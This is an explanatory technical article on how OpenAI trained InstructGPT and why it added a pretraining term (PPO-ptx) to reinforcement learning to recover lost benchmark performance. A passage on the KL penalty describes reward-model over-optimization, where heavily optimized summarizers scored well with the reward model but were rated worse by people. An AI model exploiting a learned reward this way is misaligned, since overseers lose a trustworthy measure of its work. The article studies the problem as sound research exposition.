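# Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning (PPO-ptx): what it recovered and what it cost

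## How InstructGPT was trained, and what was meant to stop it drifting

InstructGPT is a family of language models that the AI company OpenAI made by retraining GPT-3, its large text predictor from 2020, on human feedback. Because GPT-3 continues text, it may answer a request or it may add more requests like it. When researchers asked the largest GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. OpenAI wanted a model that would carry out such requests, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained one. The contractors who compared outputs preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus three points.

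The retraining also did some damage, since the first versions that went through reinforcement learning scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. OpenAI's remedy, called PPO-ptx, was to keep training the model to predict its original training text while it learned from feedback. The reasons the damage happened and the remedy looked sensible lie in how the training worked and in a safeguard it already contained.

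### Three steps from GPT-3

InstructGPT comes in three sizes, with 1.3 billion (1.3B), 6 billion (6B) and 175 billion (175B) parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each began as a GPT-3 model of the same size, already pretrained on a very large and broad sample of internet text. Pretraining adjusts the parameters so that, at each position in the text, the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The model learns skills such as translating or answering questions about a passage without being explicitly taught them, because they help it predict the next token.

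Pretraining takes nearly all the computing. Ouyang and colleagues put it at 3,640 petaflop/s-days for the 175B GPT-3, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second completes in a day. Supervised fine-tuning at that size took 4.9, and reinforcement learning with the pretraining term took 60. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI inferred that human feedback mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the later stages have little capacity to teach new ones. If that is right, what InstructGPT can do depends heavily on how much of its pretraining it keeps.

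The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token training on a small set of good examples. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the answers they thought a model should give, and the set covered about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it for 16 passes because human ratings of the model's answers kept improving, even though after one pass the model was already getting worse at predicting examples it had not seen. The 175B SFT model later became the baseline for labeler preference, the share of comparisons in which labelers choose another model's output over the SFT model's.

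In the second step, labelers ranked four to nine model outputs from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. Nine outputs give 36 pairs, so there were many more comparisons than prompts. OpenAI then used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, so that the gap between two scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response.

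One 6B reward model served all three sizes of InstructGPT. A 175B version could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable and it would have required much more compute during reinforcement learning. The reward model is only a decent imitation of the labelers. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

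In the third step, the model is trained by reinforcement learning to increase that score. Each episode consists of one customer prompt, the model's response, and the reward model's score for it. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those in responses that scored worse. A second 6B network, the value function, predicts the expected score and starts as a copy of the reward model.

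PPO itself limits how much each update changes the model. In InstructGPT's settings, its objective gives no extra credit for pushing the ratio between a token's new and old probability outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. But a full run had 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or 500 rounds of updating, and used each of the roughly 31,000 prompts about eight times. Over that many rounds, small updates can still move the model far from where it started.

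| Step | Training prompts | Labelers wrote | Customers wrote | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The last row involves no human judgment. During PPO, only the reward model scores the model's responses, including ones unlike any that labelers ranked.

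### The KL penalty

The standard protection against this is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainers keep a frozen reference model. For every token that the model in training produces, they divide the probability it gave that token by the probability the reference would have given it, take the logarithm, multiply by a weight β, and subtract the result from the reward. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the deduction is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.014. Over a response of 100 such tokens, the deduction comes to about 1.4, which is more than the difference in reward between two responses when one has a 73% chance of being preferred. A token that is less likely under the model than under the reference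 adds slightly to the reward instead, but averaged over the model's own responses the penalty cannot fall below zero.

OpenAI started PPO from a separate model, similar to the SFT model from the first step, and also used it as the reference for the penalty. This model was GPT-3 fine-tuned for only two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

The penalty used to safeguard InstructGPT predates the model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took it from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and applied it to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. They used it to reward variety in the model's output and to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only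 whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive.

With a KL penalty weighted by β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by *e* to the power of reward over β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference model. As β shrinks, reward has more influence, and a response that is very unlikely under the reference model can become likely if its reward is high enough.

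Ziegler and colleagues measured this trade-off with a 124-million-parameter model and an artificial reward, a classifier that scores how positive a text is. The further they let the model move from its reference, the higher its reward and the less natural its writing became. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance.

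The clearest evidence on over-optimization comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published a year later. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained 1.3B and 6.7B models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward of the same form with the supervised model as reference. They gave two reasons for the penalty, both found in the earlier work. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

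They then tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained summarizers at different values of β and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization produced better summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and under the heaviest optimization the two were anti-correlated.

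By the time of InstructGPT, over-optimization of the reward model was a demonstrated problem and the penalty was a known remedy. Ouyang and colleagues say they used the penalty for this purpose. It mattered even with the pretraining term in place, because labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with the penalty's coefficient, β, at 0. They also gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

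InstructGPT had a broader job than the earlier models. The 2019 models wrote 24 tokens of story or a summary of up to 75 tokens, and the 2020 models wrote summaries of fewer than 48. It hardly matters whether a model that only summarizes Reddit posts can still translate French. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT on whatever customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out its models. These prompts included stories, brainstorming, chat, rewriting and questions of all kinds, with responses of up to 1,000 tokens. OpenAI also made models of this type the default on its API, the service through which customers use its models, so they had to do everything GPT-3 had done for those customers.

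The KL penalty serves that wider purpose only partly, because it compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts. Those prompts were varied but unevenly distributed. More than 96% of OpenAI's dataset was in English, and labelers classed about 57% of the prompts as open-ended generation or brainstorming and about 18% as classification or question answering. A change in how the model handles a French sentence or a reading-comprehension passage adds almost nothing to the penalty if few prompts involve that kind of text.

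### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Training a network on new data can erode skills it already had, which machine-learning researchers call forgetting. All of a network's skills share the same parameters, and training moves those parameters in whatever direction suits the new data. A skill that the data does not exercise can therefore erode without any effect on the training score. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, give a toy example of how training shifts a model's predictions. A language model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 strongly predicts 64. After fine-tuning on that same list, it no longer predicts 64 at the start of a fresh text, though it catches on once the counting resumes. This shift is milder than losing the ability to count. Stiennon and colleagues worried about something closer to real loss, and gave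 the value function its own parameters because its updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained model early in training.

The alignment tax is the loss of ability caused by trying to make a model better behaved. Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who described the concern that aligned models would be weaker than raw ones, measured the tax for a very light intervention, a 4,600-word prompt made of 14 invented conversations with a helpful, polite and accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models noticeably worse and their 13B and 52B models better. On Lambada, a language benchmark, it slightly lowered performance at every size. These results are encouraging for prompting, but a prompt changes no parameters. The team warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more, and reinforcement learning against a reward model is a much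 heavier intervention.

OpenAI wrote that people are less likely to adopt an alignment method if it makes models worse at tasks they care about. A customer who uses GPT-3 to translate documents, for example, has good reason to stay with it if the aligned model translates worse. Ouyang and colleagues extend the worry to future, far more capable systems. If an alignment method makes such systems much worse at other tasks, developers have an incentive to leave them unaligned.

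## The first PPO models lose ground on public benchmarks

In OpenAI's first experiments with reinforcement learning, the models scored worse than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP, two public tests of reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues call a score below that of the GPT-3 model of the same size a regression. In their final comparison, they also reported regressions on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on French-to-English translation. The models that regressed are labeled PPO and were trained without the pretraining term.

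### The four benchmarks

In SQuADv2, a model reads a paragraph and answers questions about it, but about half the questions can't be answered from the paragraph. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) took an older set of answerable questions and added more than 50,000 unanswerable ones that crowdworkers had written to look just as answerable. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that prohibited the hunting of right and gray whales, and the question is what the treaty was called. The paragraph doesn't give the name, but it mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a careless reader might give as the answer. The model should abstain, and OpenAI's prompt told it to do so by answering "Not in background."

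The metric is F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If the reference is "1937" and the model writes "in 1937", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. OpenAI used the 11,873 development questions, of which 5,945 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score about 50 out of 100, compared with about 89 for humans.

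DROP questions require a calculation or a comparison as well as reading. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, give the example of a painting that sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million. The question is how much more it sold for than the estimate, and the answer, 4,300,000, does not appear in the passage. About 66% of the answers are numbers. Experts score 96.4 on F1, which Dua and colleagues set to 0 whenever the numbers in the given answer and the reference answer disagree. Ouyang and colleagues describe their metric only as the F1 score between the model's answer and the target, so they may not have applied that rule.

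*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) is a multiple-choice benchmark that pairs the true continuation of a short description, taken from a video caption or how-to article, with three machine-written ones. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath, and the right ending is that she gets it wet and it runs away again. The metric is accuracy, which is 25% for guessing and 95.6% for people.

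The translation test has 1,500 sentences and comes from WMT, an annual workshop on machine translation. The French text that year was informal and came from user comments, according to WMT's *translation task* page. The metric is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and lowers the score of output that is too short.

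### How OpenAI ran the tests

Each prompt could begin with an instruction shared by the whole test, such as a request to translate the following sentences. Where the model had to write an answer, OpenAI ran it at temperature 0, so it always produced the most probable next token, and cut the output at the first line break. The cut helps GPT-3, which tends to continue a list of questions with more questions, but it doesn't shorten a long answer written on a single line.

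On HellaSwag the model wrote nothing. OpenAI computed the probability that the model gave to each of the four endings, averaged it over the tokens so that long endings were not at a disadvantage, and counted the best-scoring ending as the model's choice. (Ouyang and colleagues write that they took the ending with the *lowest* average log probability, which must be a slip. A model that picked the least likely ending would not get 79% right.)

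The InstructGPT team ran every test with both zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, and few-shot prompts, which contain several: four further passages with their questions for SQuADv2 and DROP, and 15 solved items for HellaSwag and translation. On SQuADv2, however, even a zero-shot prompt could include earlier questions about the same paragraph with their answers. Few-shot prompts were the natural way to test a text predictor, and they remained in use after GPT-3. The team that trained the Tülu 3 models in the summer of 2024 still used a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts, with DROP among the tests, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

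### The scores at 175B

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | Plain PPO | GPT-3 to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | −20.62 |
| | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | −17.80 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | −14.45 |
| | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | −7.49 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | zero-shot | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | −0.038 |
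| | few-shot | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | −0.032 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | −14.76 |
| | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | −13.35 |

Plain PPO lost about a third of GPT-3's few-shot translation score, a quarter of its SQuADv2 score and a fifth of its DROP score. The HellaSwag fall is much smaller, but over 10,042 questions it amounts to more than 300 extra mistakes, far too many to be due to chance. On these four tests at 175B, scores fell more in the zero-shot setting, although Ouyang and colleagues write that regressions were particularly common in the few-shot setting.

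The SFT model, which was trained without reinforcement learning, had already lost some ground to GPT-3. It scored 15.79 on zero-shot DROP, which accounts for most of the gap between GPT-3 and plain PPO. But on SQuADv2 the SFT model was only 4 to 7 points behind GPT-3, and on translation only 2 to 5, while plain PPO was far below both models.

The difference between the SFT and PPO scores in the table does not isolate the effect of PPO, because PPO started from a more lightly tuned model that the table does not include. The SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes with no pretraining text.

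When Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3B model for twice the usual number of episodes, with pretraining text mixed in, it started above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and later slipped slightly below. The 1.3B SFT baseline was well below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, at 46.62 against 58.86 few-shot. So the model that reinforcement learning started from had probably not suffered the baseline's losses, and reinforcement learning may account for more of plain PPO's fall than the SFT column suggests. This evidence comes from one model size.

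### Larger models did not keep their advantage

GPT-3 gets better on all four tests as it grows from 6B to 175B. Plain PPO mostly does not:

| Few-shot score | GPT-3 6B | GPT-3 175B | PPO 6B | PPO 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 62.33 | 69.75 | 52.34 | 51.95 |
| DROP | 30.08 | 35.27 | 27.11 | 27.78 |
| HellaSwag | 0.677 | 0.791 | 0.671 | 0.759 |
| French to English | 35.49 | 39.93 | 29.96 | 26.58 |

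The two PPO models score almost the same on few-shot SQuADv2, but zero-shot the 175B model is clearly behind the smaller one, at 43.68 against 47.42. It is also behind on translation in both conditions, and it kept most of its lead only on HellaSwag. In the few-shot condition of all four tests, the 6B model lost the least from GPT-3 to PPO and the 175B model lost the most, with 1.3B in between, so the loss does not simply grow with model size.

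Ouyang and colleagues offer no explanation for this. One possible cause is tuning. They scanned a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for the two smaller models, but could try only two for 175B. They then kept the checkpoints that labelers rated highest, without considering benchmark scores. The comparison also uses only one model of each kind at each size, and, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the random seed alone may change a run's outcome.

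The translation result should worry a developer more than the average fall in scores. The usual reason to pay for a model with 29 times as many parameters is that it does better on tasks like translation, but after plain PPO the larger model translated worse than the smaller one.

### What did not fall

OpenAI also tested the models on QuAC, WSC, RTE and SST. In QuAC, the model answers a series of linked questions about one paragraph. In WSC, it works out who or what a pronoun refers to, such as who was hungry when Jane gave Joan candy "because she was hungry". In RTE, it decides whether a passage supports a conclusion, and in SST, whether a snippet from a film review is positive or negative.

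| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 175B | SFT 175B | Plain PPO 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (F1) | zero-shot | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 |
| | few-shot | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 |
| WSC (accuracy) | zero-shot | 0.740 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| | few-shot | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.654 |
| RTE (accuracy) | zero-shot | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.704 |
| | few-shot | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| SST (accuracy) | zero-shot | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.920 |
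| | few-shot | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.944 |

RTE scores rose both zero-shot and few-shot, and SST scores held steady. The RTE gain is less certain than it looks because the test has only 277 questions and GPT-3's own scores on it are erratic (the 6B model beat the 175B model). Still, plain PPO got 39 more questions right than GPT-3 zero-shot and 27 more few-shot. On QuAC, the SFT model scored higher than GPT-3 and plain PPO scored well below both. This is the clearest case of a loss that was not already present after supervised fine-tuning.

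The same results table has rows for two summarization tests, one on CNN and Daily Mail news articles and one on Reddit posts. The two rows are identical to the third decimal for all twelve models, so one is presumably a copy of the other. This report omits both because the table doesn't show which dataset the numbers belong to.

### Changed answers or lost skill

A lower score can mean that the model can no longer do the task, or that it can but now answers in a form that scores poorly on the metric. These problems need different fixes, and a customer would mind a lost ability much more than a change in form.

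There is good reason to suspect that the form of the answers lowered the scores. The reference answers on SQuADv2 are mostly short phrases from the paragraph. OpenAI's labelers wrote longer answers, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts they had made up themselves and 39 for prompts from customers, and PPO trained only on customers' prompts. Just 2.6% of OpenAI's prompt data consisted of questions to be answered from a supplied text.

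A sample in Ouyang and colleagues' paper shows how a correct answer could lose points for its wording. The prompt contains a news report on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and asks who announced it. The finished InstructGPT answered that the Supreme Court announced Ginsburg's death, while GPT-3 wrongly named Chief Justice John Roberts. If the reference were "The Supreme Court", InstructGPT's sentence would get an F1 of only 0.57 after the scoring script dropped the article, because three of its five remaining words are not in the reference. The prompt also asks what Ginsburg had told her granddaughter. GPT-3 copied out the quotation. InstructGPT paraphrased it inaccurately, saying she had asked not to be replaced before the president's term ended, when she had asked not to be replaced until there was a new president. The same answer can therefore be both worded differently from the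 reference and wrong. These samples come from the final model, not plain PPO, and Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts for variety, so they illustrate the problem without measuring it.

Half the SQuADv2 score also depends on abstaining when the passage does not contain the answer. If OpenAI's scoring compared answers with a set phrase for abstaining, a model that declined in its own words ("the passage does not give the name") would have got little or no credit. Plain PPO's zero-shot score of 43.68 is lower than a program would get by always abstaining. A model could get that score by never abstaining and scoring about 87 on the answerable questions, or by abstaining most of the time and being poor at finding answers. Ouyang and colleagues do not report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

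Worked examples show a model what form of answer to give, so the few-shot results are a rough test of whether the models had lost ability or were only answering in the wrong form. On DROP, the SFT model went from 15.79 zero-shot to 35.85 with four example passages, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still subtract and compare, and most of its zero-shot loss must have come from not knowing what kind of answer to give. Plain PPO also improved with examples, from 13.08 to 27.78, but stayed 7.5 points below GPT-3. On SQuADv2 and translation, the examples closed little of the gap. Either plain PPO had lost some ability, or its new way of answering was too ingrained for a few examples to undo.

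When Hugging Face added DROP to its *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, and the company investigated because this seemed odd. The leaderboard used a different implementation from OpenAI's, so its results are not evidence of a fault in OpenAI's scores, but they are a reason not to treat a DROP score as a direct measure of reasoning ability.

BLEU has a similar weakness. If the reference reads "I am paid decently, but not extravagantly", the translation "My salary is decent, though nothing extravagant" has the right meaning but shares no words with it. The WMT organizers (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) wrote in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* that automatic metrics help in development but "must be grounded in human evaluation". OpenAI reported no human ratings of these translations. InstructGPT often replied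 in English to instructions in other languages, but that probably doesn't explain the loss, because this test required English. A loss of 13 BLEU points seems a lot for looser wording alone, though I would not put a number on how much of the loss it explains.

HellaSwag is the best evidence that more than the form of the answers changed. The model writes nothing in that test, so wordiness cannot lower its score, yet plain PPO still fell below GPT-3 both zero-shot and few-shot. But the SFT baseline fell too, and few-shot it fell further than PPO. The models may not have lost common sense, though. The right endings in HellaSwag are human-written web text and the wrong ones are machine-written, and Zellers and colleagues showed that models can do well on such tests by picking up differences in style. On HellaSwag's predecessor, the earlier language model BERT got 74.8% right when it saw only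 the endings, against 86.7% with the context. Fine-tuning that makes ordinary web prose less probable to a model could therefore lower its HellaSwag score.

The WSC results support the same conclusion as HellaSwag's. The model does write an answer on WSC, but OpenAI's scoring accepted any response that contained the right name, so extra words had little effect on the score. Plain PPO's few-shot accuracy still fell from 0.798 to 0.654, which is 15 more mistakes on 104 questions.

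Ouyang and colleagues do not separate the two explanations. They treat the falls as lost performance and look for a way to prevent them. But they released their models' outputs on the tests that involve writing, so other researchers could measure how long the answers are or have people grade them for correctness regardless of wording.

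## Adding pretraining text to the PPO objective

OpenAI's remedy was to keep training on GPT-3's pretraining text by adding a second term to the objective that reinforcement learning maximizes. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as mixing the pretraining gradients into the PPO gradients. A gradient is the list of directions in which to adjust each parameter.

### The combined objective

With its symbols slightly simplified, Equation 2 in their paper is:

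objective(φ) = E<sub>(x, y) ∼ model</sub> [ r(x, y) − β log( π<sub>φ</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) ) ] + γ E<sub>x ∼ pretraining</sub> [ log π<sub>φ</sub>(x) ]

Here φ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, π<sub>φ</sub> for the probabilities the model gives to text, and E for an average. The first average runs over episodes. In it, x is a customer's prompt, y is a response that the current model has sampled, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The part with β is the KL penalty for the whole response, with β at 0.02 and π<sub>ref</sub> the frozen reference model. (Ouyang and colleagues label that model "SFT", but it is the lightly tuned one from which PPO started.)

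The second average runs over passages of pretraining text. Here x is a whole passage, not divided into prompt and response, and π<sub>φ</sub>(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. This term does not use the reward model. Its weight is the pretraining coefficient γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8 in the final models after trying a range of values. Setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO.

The log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the passage has a probability of 0.01, whose natural logarithm is −4.61. Raising the last token's probability to 0.2 raises the logarithm to −3.91. If training produces this gain of 0.69 in every passage, the objective rises by 19.3, because the pretraining term is multiplied by 27.8. A gain of 1 in reward, enough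 for labelers to prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, adds only 1.

The pretraining term influences training much less than its large size relative to the reward implies, because GPT-3 had already been pretrained on this kind of text and had little to gain from a short run of more. When a model predicts the text as well as it can, small changes to the parameters barely change how well it predicts, and the gradient of the term is close to zero. Once reinforcement learning moves the parameters away from that point, the gradient grows and opposes the move. The term therefore acts mostly as a brake, and only on changes that make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

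OpenAI also shifted the reward before reinforcement learning so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. Reward-model training determines only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The shift adds the same constant to every episode, so it does not change which parameters maximize the objective. It also leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and the effect of γ depends on the size of those differences.

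### Why predicting text keeps the model close to its pretraining

Maximizing the log-likelihood of some text is the same as minimizing a KL divergence from the distribution of that text to the model. Write p(x) for the probability of a passage x in the pretraining distribution, the one from which OpenAI draws its passages. The divergence is the average, over passages from p, of the logarithm of p(x) over π<sub>φ</sub>(x). The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the average splits in two:

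KL(p ‖ π<sub>φ</sub>) = E<sub>x ∼ p</sub> [ log p(x) ] − E<sub>x ∼ p</sub> [ log π<sub>φ</sub>(x) ]

The first part depends only on the text, so it stays constant during training. The second part is the negative of the average in Equation 2. Raising the log-likelihood therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and their gradients differ only in sign.

A one-token example shows how log-likelihood and divergence are related. Suppose that in the pretraining text a certain sentence opening continues with "mat" half the time, "floor" a quarter of the time and "sofa" a quarter of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities has an expected log-likelihood of −1.04 and a divergence of 0 from the text. A model that gives "mat" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has an expected log-likelihood of −1.26 and a divergence of 0.22, so the log-likelihood falls by as much as the divergence rises.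 No model can score above −1.04 here, because the text itself is that unpredictable.

This divergence is called the forward KL, because it averages over the target text. The KL penalty runs the other way and averages over the model's own responses, and the two react very differently when a model drops something it used to know. Let the model in the example move nearly all of its probability for "sofa" to the other two words, in proportion:

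| Model's probability for "sofa" | Forward KL, averaged over the text | Reverse KL, averaged over the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| 0.00001 | 2.32 | 0.29 |

The forward KL keeps growing because a quarter of the text still contains "sofa", a word to which the model now gives almost no probability. The reverse KL levels off at 0.29 because it is measured on the model's own output, where "sofa" no longer appears. Forgetting often happens this way, with the right continuation losing probability. The forward KL is well suited to detecting this if the text contains such cases, and GPT-3's training text was broad enough to teach it translation and question answering.

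Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the pretraining term as a way to keep a model close to a chosen dataset, which is slightly different from keeping it close to GPT-3. The KL penalty compares the model with a frozen copy, including that copy's flaws. The pretraining term compares the model with the text, so it would also reward the model for predicting that text better than GPT-3 did.

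The extra term is more principled than Wan suspects in *Understanding PPO for LLMs*, a blog post that works through InstructGPT's method from scratch. Wan finds the term "vaguely crazy" and wonders whether it is just an engineering hack, but subtracting a fixed penalty, γ, from the reward for each unit of forward KL is a standard way to handle a constraint. The derivation does not determine the value of γ, though, and OpenAI chose it by trial.

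### One update, step by step

Equation 2 describes what training should maximize, but its two averages need different treatment. The pretraining passages are fixed, so the program can differentiate their log-likelihood directly, as it did in pretraining. The model itself generates the responses in the episode average, so they change when its parameters change. PPO handles this with advantages. A token's advantage measures how much better the response turned out than the value function predicted. As Wan also points out, Ouyang and colleagues use PPO but never print its clipped objective, so Equation 2 alone is not enough to write the program.

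*Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes training a 7B chat model called Beaver with the InstructGPT procedure, gives a fuller version of the reward. The last token of the response receives the reward model's score, and every earlier token receives 0. Each token also has its own KL penalty subtracted. Generalized advantage estimation then passes credit for the final score back along the response. OpenAI applied no discount in that estimate for InstructGPT, so a token's distance from the end does not by itself shrink the reward that counts toward it.

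Each iteration of InstructGPT's training starts with 512 customer prompts. The model samples one response to each at temperature 1, drawing every token with the probability it assigns. The reward model scores the responses, and the program subtracts the KL penalty and uses the value function's estimates to compute the advantages. It then splits the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64 and makes one update per minibatch.

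Within an update, the program computes the PPO gradient from the 64 episodes and stores it in the gradient buffers, which hold one number for every parameter. It then computes the gradient of the log-likelihood on a fresh set of pretraining passages, multiplies it by γ, and adds it to the same buffers. The optimizer, Adam, changes the parameters only after both gradients have been added. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the buffers hold the gradient of the whole objective, and the machine never has to keep both computations in memory at once.

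In outline:

```
repeat 500 times:
    prompts    = 512 customer prompts
    responses  = sample(model, prompts, temperature = 1)
    rewards    = reward_model(prompts, responses)
    penalties  = 0.02 * log(p_model / p_reference)     # one per token
    advantages = estimate(rewards, penalties, value_function)

    for each minibatch of 64 episodes:                 # 8 minibatches
        buffers  = 0
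        buffers += gradient of clipped PPO objective(minibatch)
        passages = 512 random passages of GPT-3 training text
        buffers += 27.8 * gradient of log_likelihood(passages)
        adam_step(model, buffers)
        update(value_function, minibatch)
```

Setting 27.8 to 0, or deleting the two lines that deal with passages, gives plain PPO.

The clipping that limits PPO's updates applies only to the episodes, not to the pretraining gradient. Clipping probably matters less here than in other uses of PPO, because OpenAI passed over each batch only once. At the first of the eight minibatches, the model is still the one that wrote the responses, so every probability ratio is exactly 1 and nothing is clipped.

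At that point the two gradients have the same form. PPO raises the log-probability of each response token in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. The pretraining term raises the log-probability of each passage in proportion to γ, which is 27.8. A pretraining passage therefore has the same effect as a response with a constant advantage of 27.8, except that the model did not write it and no reward model judged it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training system on this similarity in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They store pretraining text, human demonstrations and the model's own successful answers as token sequences with a weight on each token, and train on all of them with one likelihood loss.

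The run's totals follow from a few settings:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 256,000 episodes ÷ 512 | 500 |
| Updates per iteration | 512 ÷ 64 | 8 |
| Updates in the whole run | 500 × 8 | 4,000 |
| Pretraining passages per update | 64 × 8 | 512 |
| Pretraining passages in the whole run | 4,000 × 512 | 2,048,000 |

The 8 in the fourth row is the pretraining data ratio, the number of pretraining examples per episode. OpenAI chose it as a compromise between training speed and how well the model kept predicting its pretraining text. The number of minibatches per iteration is also 8, but only by coincidence.

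Ouyang and colleagues do not state how long a pretraining example was. The models could read about 2,000 tokens at a time, so the 2 million examples contained at most about 4 billion tokens. The responses were limited to 1,000 tokens each, so they contained at most 256 million tokens in total, and probably far fewer. Most of the text in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage was therefore pretraining text. The run reused its customer prompts, but nearly all the pretraining passages were new to it because OpenAI drew them at random from a very large collection.

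### What a coefficient of 27.8 means

The coefficient γ = 27.8 does not by itself determine how strongly the pretraining text influences training. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying the whole objective by ten would hardly change the steps. The influence of the pretraining text depends on the size of its gradient relative to the PPO gradient, which γ only partly determines.

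The effect of γ also depends on the scale of the reward. If a reward model's scores spread twice as widely as OpenAI's, the advantages and the PPO gradient double, and a γ of 27.8 has half the relative effect it had in InstructGPT. Training choices can easily change this scale. Beaver's developers, for example, penalized large scores when training the reward model for the second and third rounds, but not the first. Their pretraining coefficient was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, with a β of 0.1, five times OpenAI's. These coefficients can't be compared with 27.8, and even comparing them with each other would be risky. They also weight different text from InstructGPT's, because Beaver's developers had no access to their base model's pretraining data and instead used the Stanford Alpaca dataset, a collection of instructions with answers.

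Some PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to the same standard deviation, which removes most of the influence of the reward's scale. The description of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning does not specify whether it included this step.

The largest uncertainty is how Ouyang and colleagues combined the losses of individual tokens, which they do not state for either the pretraining term or the PPO term. Equation 2 sums the log-probabilities of a passage's tokens, but programs that train language models usually report and minimize the average per token. For the PPO term, Lambert gives the token-averaged version in slides for a course that goes with his textbook. This version adds up the losses of all generated tokens and divides by their number, so long responses count for more than short ones. *Lecture 4* of the course covers the trade-offs between averaging per token,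 averaging per sequence, and dividing by a fixed length.

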